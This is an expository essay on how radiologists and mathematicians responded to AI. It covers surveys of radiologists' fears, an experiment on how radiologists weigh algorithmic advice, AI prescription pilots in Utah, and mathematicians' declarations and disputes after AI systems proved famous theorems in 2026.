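In a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 185 of 690 respondents had used AI for diagnosis, and about three-quarters of those 185 considered its results generally reliable, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*. How much time AI saves depends on the tool. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic helped develop one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (The Star, 2025). In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging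 Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says that tools for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone must check which detections are false.

### What radiologists feared in 2019

The best-known survey of radiologists' fears about AI predates generative AI. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert et al., 2021) polled radiologists, including trainees, in 54 mostly European countries between April and July 2019. When asked whether AI put the diagnostic radiologist's job in danger, 13% said yes, 25% said maybe and 62% said no. The paper combines the first two groups and reports that 38% feared replacement, but most of that 38% expected their role to change without anyone replacing them. Only 42 respondents (4%) expected AI to replace radiologists completely.

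Radiologists who knew more about AI were less afraid. After adjusting for differences such as age and gender, the odds of being afraid were about 0.4 times as high for people with intermediate or advanced knowledge as for the comparison group. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group were afraid, about 29 of every 100 similar people with that knowledge would be.

People with only basic knowledge seemed more afraid, with a ratio of 1.56. Huisman and colleagues suggest that people who know a little about AI see its promise but not its limits. The 1.56 estimate is too precise to be a comparison with the 47 respondents who had never heard of AI, so the ratios may have different baselines. The finding that people with more knowledge were less afraid is safer.

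Respondents who knew more about AI were also more open to it. Nearly half of respondents (48%) had what the researchers call an open and proactive attitude, meaning that they would use AI, wanted to learn about it, would work with data scientists, and thought radiologists should lead its development. The researchers describe such people as early adopters, although few hospitals had any AI at the time. The link partly follows from how the attitude was defined, because someone who has already studied AI will probably say they want to learn more.

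Among the three national societies that emailed the survey, only 3.9% of members responded. Respondents also rated their own knowledge. Huisman and colleagues think fear was probably higher among radiologists in general.

Later studies used different questions, so they cannot show whether fear has risen or fallen. In *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 3,666 Chinese trainees, 72% had used AI or related methods at work, 30% expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists, and 78% thought radiologists should embrace it. In *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 18 radiologists, 11 were positive about AI and only four mentioned concern about job losses.

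### Why knowledge calmed radiologists

Hartley and colleagues found the opposite among American workers. Those who spent more hours using AI at work were more afraid of losing their jobs to it. The difference may come from what the tools could do. A typical radiology tool in 2019 looked for one kind of abnormality, so people who learned about it also learned how much it left out. A chatbot in 2026 can do a much larger part of an office worker's job.

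On this account, radiologists who know AI well should become more afraid as the tools improve. The 2026 interviews show little sign of this, but 18 people are too few to rule it out. The radiologists with mixed views also still described current AI as overhyped or limited to specific tasks.

Knowing about AI is also different from using it, since a radiologist can understand how an algorithm works without having one at the hospital. People who find AI interesting may study it because they are not afraid of it. Radiologists who learned more about AI may also have learned how many legal obstacles would keep a good algorithm from taking their job.

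### Losing status and losing control

Doctors can feel threatened by AI without expecting to lose their jobs. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a 2026 review of Italian research, describes a survey in which 89% of radiologists did not fear losing their jobs to AI, but 60% saw a risk to their reputation compared with other doctors.

Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) separated two such threats in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*. Between 2017 and 2019 they surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians online. Participants read about Sherlock, an invented system based on IBM's Watson. In the description, Sherlock ranks treatment options for a patient and agrees with panels of leading cancer specialists 90% of the time.

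The researchers distinguish a threat to professional recognition, which covers losing expert status or a place in the hospital hierarchy, from a threat to professional capabilities. Despite its name, the second mostly concerns control. Its statements describe having less autonomy, less say over tests and treatment, and less influence on patient care. Participants also rated how much the system threatened their sense of self, for example by making them feel less competent, and how much they resisted letting it change their work.

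| Average score | Medical students | Experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to recognition (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Threat to capabilities (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Threat to sense of self (1 to 6) | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Resistance to the system (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.13 |

When the researchers considered both threats together, only the threat to capabilities directly predicted resistance. Each extra point on that scale went with about 0.4 points more resistance. Threats to recognition made people feel worse about themselves, and were linked to resistance only through that feeling. Part of the result may come from the wording, because someone who fears that physicians will have less control over medical decisions will almost inevitably agree that they do not want Sherlock to change how they make clinical decisions.

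Students felt more threatened than practising doctors on every measure. One sentence in the article describes the difference in threats to capabilities as insignificant, but this looks like a misprint, because the table and the test statistic show it was significant. In a Swiss survey described in *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, students were also more likely than radiologists to see AI as a threat to radiology, while radiologists worried more about losing work to other specialities.

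This goes against the idea that people judge AI more harshly the closer it comes to their own work, because AI was closer to the practising doctors' work than to the students'. Students have more of their careers ahead of them and have not yet acquired the skills that make experienced doctors feel hard to replace. The students were also less familiar with such systems, and 72% of them were women, compared with 40% of the physicians. The sample included very few radiologists.

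### Radiologists with an algorithm's advice

Surveys cannot show whether doctors rely on AI as much as they should. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023). They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an algorithm's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

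The algorithm alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, they moved their estimates 18% closer to the algorithm's, but were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the algorithm was confident that a patient did not have a condition and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

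Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from one's own reading

Someone who combined their own reading with the AI's prediction perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would count the prediction as evidence only where it added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so b was smaller than d, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

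Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has fluid in the chest. She sees a faint shadow and raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The algorithm has detected the same shadow and also gives 70%. This tells her nothing new, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats the prediction as fresh evidence, she multiplies her odds by 7/3 again and reaches 84%. If she treats it as fresh evidence but gives it only half its proper weight, she reaches 78%, which is still too high. But if the algorithm had based its 70% on something she missed, 84% would have been right and 78% too low.

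Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, because of these errors, hospitals would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist helped by AI. Better training might change this, since the best possible combination of the two would beat either alone.

Only 16% of the radiologists thought the tool inaccurate, and about 60% had used AI in radiology before, so their reluctance did not come from a low opinion of it. Like the security professionals who gave little weight to advice, they relied too much on their own judgement. But they also had real expertise that the algorithm lacked, even though they combined it badly with the AI's output. The experiment used an academic algorithm from 2019 and cannot show how radiologists would treat a better one.

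### Three surveys of American physicians

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, surveyed physicians in all specialities in August 2023, November 2024 and January 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of all three surveys.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one AI tool in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
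| Unsure which AI tools their practice offers | not asked | 18% | 9% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |

The AMA announced that 81% of physicians use AI, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. Without them, the share is 72%, which is still almost double the share in 2023, although the 2026 survey listed more tools and included people who had not finished the questionnaire.

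Physicians' use of AI rose by 34 points in under three years, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose by only 7 points. Another 40% were equally excited and concerned in 2026. Physicians' opinion of AI improved as they used it more, whereas software developers' opinion probably worsened. But the two professions used it for different things. Physicians mostly used AI for reading and paperwork, such as summaries of research (39%), care instructions and progress notes (30%), and chart summaries (28%). Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

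Doctors are less comfortable when someone else uses AI to interpret results. Most were happy for patients to ask a chatbot about medications, but 46% would never or rarely want patients to use one to interpret radiology results, and 49% said the same of pathology results. They may know that patients cannot spot the mistakes, or they may want to keep that work for doctors, but the survey cannot separate these explanations.

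Many physicians also worry that AI will erode medical skills. Seventy percent were concerned about this for students and trainees, 40% for colleagues, and 28% for themselves. Among physicians with under ten years in practice, 35% worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty. The greater worry about others resembles the general-personal gap in surveys about jobs, although trainees may really be at greater risk because they have not yet learned to do what the AI does for them. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) raises the problem that Anthropic called a paradox of supervision.

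Physicians set conditions for using AI:

- Evidence: 88% said it was important that a trusted body check a tool's safety and effectiveness and keep monitoring them.
- Privacy: 86% wanted assurances about data from their practice and the company that supplies its records system.
- Liability: clear rules on who is responsible for errors ranked highest among the regulations that would increase their trust.
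- Control: 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it.

Fewer than half of the physicians said it mattered whether other physicians they knew used a tool. But 10 of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* said that colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in AI. Physicians may therefore underestimate how much they listen to their peers, whom Rogers considered central to adoption.

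### Why doctors accepted AI

Rules about who may practise medicine protect doctors from the kind of competition that illustrators face. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Even if a hospital had an algorithm that outperformed its radiologists, it would still need one of them to read the scan before these programmes would pay. The government rule gives radiologists a protection similar to the one the typographical union had to win by persuading employers that only trained printers should run the Linotype.

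Legal responsibility is another reason for hospitals to keep a doctor involved. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue, but it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed it. Doctors are also cautious because they may be blamed for following the AI or for ignoring it.

Better tools are a likely reason that use nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, since the largest increase was in summarising research, which language models had become good at. These rules changed little over that period, so they cannot explain the increase, but they may explain why it caused so little alarm about jobs.

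Rising demand for scans also helped. When there are too many for the available radiologists, a tool that saves an hour shortens the queue, though in a shrinking market it could lead to someone losing their job. Each extra scan needs a radiologist's time, much as each extra newspaper column needed a Linotype operator's. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist whose company sells AI for writing reports, says radiologists read more studies each year for lower payments and burn out. In the AMA survey, 73% of those asked expected AI to improve doctors' wellbeing by reducing administrative work.

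Doctors also had some control over what AI did. They could keep diagnosis for themselves and let AI write the notes, which spared them the loss of control that was associated with resistance in the study by Jussupow and colleagues.

American radiologists had all these advantages at once, so their experience cannot show which mattered most. It fits the prediction that secure pay eases the fear of losing income but does not remove other objections. Doctors worry less about losing their jobs than about reputation, skills, privacy and safety.

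### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Some of these protections are now weakening. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" radiology practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and sometimes improve diagnosis. If insurers began paying for scans read only by AI, hospitals could divide cases between radiologists and AI, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, and need fewer radiologists for the same number of scans.

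Utah has gone further by relaxing its licensing rules for trials of AI. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calls the programme the first of its kind in the country. The system can renew 191 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

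In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately, as reported in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They had learned of the programme only after the state approved it. The board argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state refused, saying that the system was operating safely and that physicians were overseeing it in its current phase, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

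Results from the first five months partly support both sides. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the physicians who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. If the physicians were right, the other 9% is a lot of questionable renewals for a system meant to work alone, but Agarwal's radiologists show that doctors who disagree with an algorithm are not always right.

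In October 2026 Utah approved a second pilot, in which AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. It chooses from a short list of topical treatments, and the service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month agreement with the company (2026) states that it is not an endorsement.

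The board's main stated objection was patient safety, and its letter, as reported, did not mention doctors' income. But the board also decides who may practise medicine in Utah, and the state had let a company do some medical work without consulting it. Doctors welcome AI for writing notes but may oppose it for refills, partly because they choose how to use the notes and had no say in the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, did not reject the technology outright when it wrote to the board in June, but asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. No survey has yet measured what most doctors think of the pilots.

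Liability for a harmful prescription is also unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace for *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided who would be liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. If courts and insurers accept such policies, companies will have one less reason to pay for a doctor's signature.

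## Mathematicians: from early use to public protest

Unlike radiologists, mathematicians have no licensing rules to keep an algorithm from replacing them. AI companies can publish proofs without mathematicians' consent, and in 2026 they solved some of the field's most famous problems.

A computer can also check a mathematical proof step by step. The scientists Anthropic interviewed in 2025 held back from using AI mainly because they could not rely on its output. Mathematicians have less and less reason to share this concern, so their reaction shows what else professionals object to about AI.

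Mathematicians have no equivalent of Stack Overflow's annual survey. Their opinions appear in declarations, lectures, essays and interviews, mostly by prominent people with strong views.

### The results of 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved an open problem in geometry. According to Futurism, the company called this the first time AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics".

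On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth flow can become infinite. OpenAI's proof shows that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

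On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

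### Enthusiasm in April

Mathematicians' interest in AI grew quickly after July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, published in April 2026, describes "early adopters" who had dismissed the models as too error-prone and then found that the models could help with new research.

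The best known of them was Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in 2006. Tao and three colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, tried 67 problems on AlphaEvolve, a system that writes computer programs and keeps improving the most successful ones. It beat the best known solution on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the team, thought an expert might have needed months for any one of these results, whereas the team needed a day or two.

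Tao expected mathematics to "look and feel altogether different". But he was praising AI for searching through long lists of fairly easy problems, work he called "tedious and thankless". He compared AI systems to jumping robots that could get up a six-foot wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". His position then was like that of the translator who gives a chatbot her tax letters. Five months later, OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes.

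Some colleagues already used AI closer to the core of their work. Ernest Ryu, also at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT to prove that a well-known method for finding the lowest point of a function always converges, which had been an open question for 42 years. A few months later he took leave to join OpenAI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, said that an AI system's proof of a simple case had given his team the idea for a general one, though he could not say whose idea it was.

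Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, was more cautious. He feared that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding, and said that "there are valuable things in our culture which we should try to keep". He thinks there are endless ways to formulate any piece of mathematics, and that people choose among them by human values, partly as artists do. Geordie Williamson, who had worked with AI for years and was excited by it, told the field's largest annual conference in January that he understood the fear, because people had dedicated their lives to a craft whose value might greatly diminish.

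### The Leiden Declaration

The first organised response began before most of these results. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and philosophers met at a workshop in Leiden, in the Netherlands. Sixteen of them then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the sixteen, told Gizmodo that the process "tested everyone's patience". They published the declaration on 2 June.

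The International Mathematical Union, the field's world body, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. More than 130 people had signed it by the time it appeared, and 4,443 had signed by late July, according to the declaration's *Signatories* list.

The group saw five threats. AI produces arguments that look like proofs but contain errors. It draws on published work without crediting the people who did it. Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can evaluate them. And researchers may choose problems because AI can solve them rather than because they matter.

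Its requests differ by audience:

- Researchers should disclose the tools they use, look for the human work behind an AI result and credit it, and take full responsibility for errors.
- Publishers and professional organisations should set rules on disclosure and authorship, insist on peer review, and let authors refuse to have their work used as training data.
- Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues, and let employees speak openly about company policy.
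- Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public alternatives to its tools.

According to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration*, the Declaration does not call for a ban. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, one of its sixteen authors, had told Quanta Magazine that chatbots had become good conversation partners despite their many mistakes. Like the printers who rented Linotypes while bargaining over who would run them, he could use the technology and still want rules for it.

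Other supporters of the Declaration kept further away from AI. According to the University of Edinburgh, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze thinks about his ideas without AI, comparing them to children he would not want AI to educate. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant but considers most of its current use "a total mess".

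AI companies want mathematics partly to train their models. Because software can check a formal proof automatically, a company can generate huge numbers of problems, have a model attempt them, and reward it for the proofs that pass. The company hopes this will also improve the model's reasoning about other things. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, told Scientific American that commercial interest also makes companies secretive. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

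Part of the Declaration soon looked outdated. Its advice to governments included "Don't believe the hype", on the grounds that companies overstate what their products can do, but three months later an AI system had solved a million-dollar problem. The requests about credit, secrecy and control do not depend on AI being weak, and the September success arguably made them more urgent.

### From Tao's lecture to the medallists' statement

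In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July, Tao asked the audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to think about what they would then want from mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* summarises his answer.

Tao divided solving a problem into stages. Someone has to find a proof and verify it, and AI is good at both. Then people have to explain it, colleagues have to find it worth using, and eventually the result should reach a textbook, where engineers and physicists look for mathematics. A 100,000-line proof that nobody understands is unlikely to reach the explanation stage. Mathematicians used to publish their results and say little about how they had reached them, which Tao said "worked until we figured out a way to automate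 outcomes without process."

He still wanted mathematicians to decide for themselves where to use AI. By September his tone had changed. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he called the video "that infamous advertisement" on his blog, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. He wrote that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

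Two days later he and 24 other Fields medallists released a statement, which he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark, and that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

The medallists argued that famous problems worked as landmarks because nobody could solve one without new ideas. A solution was a reliable sign that understanding had grown, and other mathematicians would spend years studying and simplifying it. AI can now produce the solution without that growth, just as a chatbot can write a student's essay without the student understanding the subject. The medallists feared that mass production of true or false statements "could destroy fertile ground", and that without mathematicians willing to develop AI's ideas, "the crucial human transmission chain" would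 be lost.

| | Leiden Declaration | Medallists' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June 2026 | 11 September 2026 |
| Authors | 16 researchers, over eight months | 25 Fields medallists, in about a week |
| Signatures | 4,443 by late July | More than 7,200 by 16 September |
| Errors in AI proofs | One of five threats | No complaint |
| Requests | Detailed, for each audience | A general call to act urgently |

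The signatures are weak evidence of what most mathematicians think, because signing takes little effort and a person who agrees with half of a text cannot sign only that half.

Tao's path seems to fit the observation about early adopters. He praised AI while it did tedious searches and protested when it took over the problems that earn mathematicians their reputations. But the companies' behaviour changed at the same time as AI's abilities, and he explains his protest by the companies' behaviour. Some of his objections were also older. In April he worried that AI would discourage students from building "their mental muscles", and the July lecture already contained most of the medallists' argument about understanding. He did not turn against the technology itself, since the statement he signed accepts that AI could accelerate genuine mathematical study.

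The newsletter Ultracold reported in a summer interview that he saw a deep crisis of practices and values. His change matters beyond his own work because mathematicians look to him for guidance, as Coda Story describes. Rogers found that early adopters influence their peers in this way.

Some mathematicians' fears went well beyond their profession. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development and the possible risk to humanity's existence. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians could see the pace of progress more clearly than most scientists. Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

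### Who found the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes result also started a dispute over credit. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) and *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* (Washenko, 2026) covered it on the day of the announcement. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

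Outsiders can hardly judge who is right, because OpenAI owns the records of what its staff saw and its systems processed. By contrast, a mathematician who suspects a colleague of taking an idea can usually compare drafts, letters and talks. The difficulty of checking OpenAI's conduct is a practical effect of the secrecy the Leiden group complained about.

Buckmaster's quarrel was about which people deserved the credit, not about using AI in mathematics, which both sides had done. On 20 November he and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up, this time with no outside force, as Tao reported on his blog.

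Nobody has settled how to credit AI either. The Leiden group wants only humans to get credit. OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

### What remains after the computer has checked

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. It does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines primes to include 1. Lean would accept a correct proof of the resulting statement, but that proof would not prove the original conjecture.

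Experts can guard against this by reading the statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They do not have to read 17 million lines to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so doubt about the output cannot explain why mathematicians objected to a computer-checked result.

Unreliable proofs were the first threat on the Leiden group's list in June, while the medallists did not complain in September that AI's proofs were wrong. Errors may have become less important in between, but this is only weak evidence because different people wrote the two texts. Many AI-written papers also have no computer-checked proof, and Joel David Hamkins of Notre Dame told Quanta Magazine that an "ocean of slop" was overwhelming journals.

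Of the four other objections, one is about credit, as in the Buckmaster dispute. Another is about control, because a few companies own the strongest systems and choose which problems to attack.

A third concern is careers. New PhDs lack the job security of Fields medallists. A student might spend two years on a problem her supervisor chose to develop her skills, and a company might then solve it in an afternoon. She may have learned just as much, but she loses the result that would have helped her find a job. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the website Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász of Oxford admits that he and other mathematicians fear for their jobs. He thinks many statements confuse this fear with the aim of research.

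The last objection is that proofs without human understanding miss the point of mathematics. It is the hardest to assess because it would be convenient for mathematicians to believe.

### Is understanding a principle or a defence?

Some mathematicians put understanding ahead of proofs long before today's language models, which is the best evidence that they do so on principle and not in defence against AI. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) builds on Thurston's essay and treats proofs as what is left over from the work, not as its product.

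The medallists also have little to gain. Nobody will take back their medals, and their salaries do not depend on the next theorem.

People can learn from problems they fail to solve, too. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying as a boy to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

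- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He found that for any power n the process ends in the constant n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n, so 6 for cubes). This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the subject much better when teachers later covered it. If an AI had given him the proof, he would have missed out on that understanding.

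Timothy Gowers also has a Fields Medal but refused to sign the medallists' statement. He thinks mathematicians fall on a spectrum between solving problems in order to understand and understanding in order to solve problems. He worried that many people, including him, could take the statement to mean that their mathematical temperament was wrong.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, most loves solving hard problems and being first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He took temporary leave from mathematics to work for an AI company (Google DeepMind according to the magazine Plus, OpenAI according to other reports). In his medal lecture, he predicted that within a few years AI would surpass people at conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. He said some version of mathematics would be lost, "and it's ok to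 grieve that."

Tsimerman would have less to grieve if the aim of mathematics were only understanding. His case suggests that, for some mathematicians, the contest made the work worth doing, and that they are now losing that part of it.

The profession's habits are the best evidence for the sceptical view. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that universities have always rewarded papers. Departments count publications and citations, and postdocs' careers depend on their publication lists. Doğan argues that it is strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He was also unsurprised that companies have commercial aims, and thought mathematicians looked naive complaining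 about this after Tao and others had spent years encouraging them to engage with AI.

The stress on credit raises a similar doubt. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, criticises it, arguing that human credit will probably become diluted whatever mathematicians do. If understanding is what matters, whose name is on the theorem should matter less. The Leiden group could reply that credit decides who gets a job, and that without jobs nobody would be left to understand the mathematics.

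Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in the same article and predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a celebrated problem, and nobody mourns it now that satellites do it. He would also count it as a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

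Nguyen works for a company that benefits from this view, but the argument deserves an answer. The longitude example works because sailors wanted to know where they were, and satellites give their position. The dispute is over whether a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians what they wanted. Such a proof may give engineers what they want, though Tao's point about textbooks suggests that they also need someone to explain the result.

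The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's forecast about radiologists, offers a more sympathetic comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). Library users once discovered books by looking at those shelved next to the one they wanted. Online search ended that, although people valued it and libraries tried to preserve it.

Until recently, mathematicians did not have to choose between the two views. Solving a hard problem required new understanding, so a prize for the first solution rewarded both, and solutions were easier to count. AI has now separated solutions from understanding. Understanding was probably always a sincere aim, but universities did not mainly pay for it, and many people who shared the aim also enjoyed winning.

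An AI that explains mathematics well would help to tell the motives apart. If it proved a theorem and then taught it so clearly that a student mastered it in a week, people who care about human understanding should be pleased, while people who value being among the few who understand should be more worried. Vakil's team has already experienced some of this, since the clarity of the AI's proof gave them their idea. But Gowers learned by struggling with the problem himself, which suggests a limit to what people can learn from an AI's explanations.

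Gowers also shows that people don't always protest in proportion to what they lose. His group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models succeeded without those insights, which removed one of the group's main reasons to exist. He has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, though the company has never paid him.

### Use after the protest

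In April, Quanta Magazine was still writing about early adopters of AI. By late November, according to the magazine, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

As in other professions, the true share could be higher because some people hide their use. Part of the growth may also come from authors becoming more open about their use, since the Leiden group and others were asking them to disclose it. A disclosure can cover anything from a literature search to the whole proof. Kretschmer (2026), who wants journals to make detailed disclosure compulsory, includes one in his own essay, *On AI Disclosures*. He used a chatbot to find and check facts and to remind him of words, but wrote the text himself.

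The closest thing to a survey of mathematicians is a count in De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). In the week after the medallists' statement, he checked every new paper in two areas of mathematics for a statement about AI, and wrote to a set of authors about their responsibility to report their methods. The count measures what authors disclose, but not whether they like AI, trust it or feel threatened by it.

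Heavy users can share the protesters' concerns. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking language models to find references, write code and try to prove things. Two or three other models look for mistakes in any promising argument, and Idrissi then reads it critically. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem, but is also "extremely concerned" about AI's environmental, economic and political consequences.
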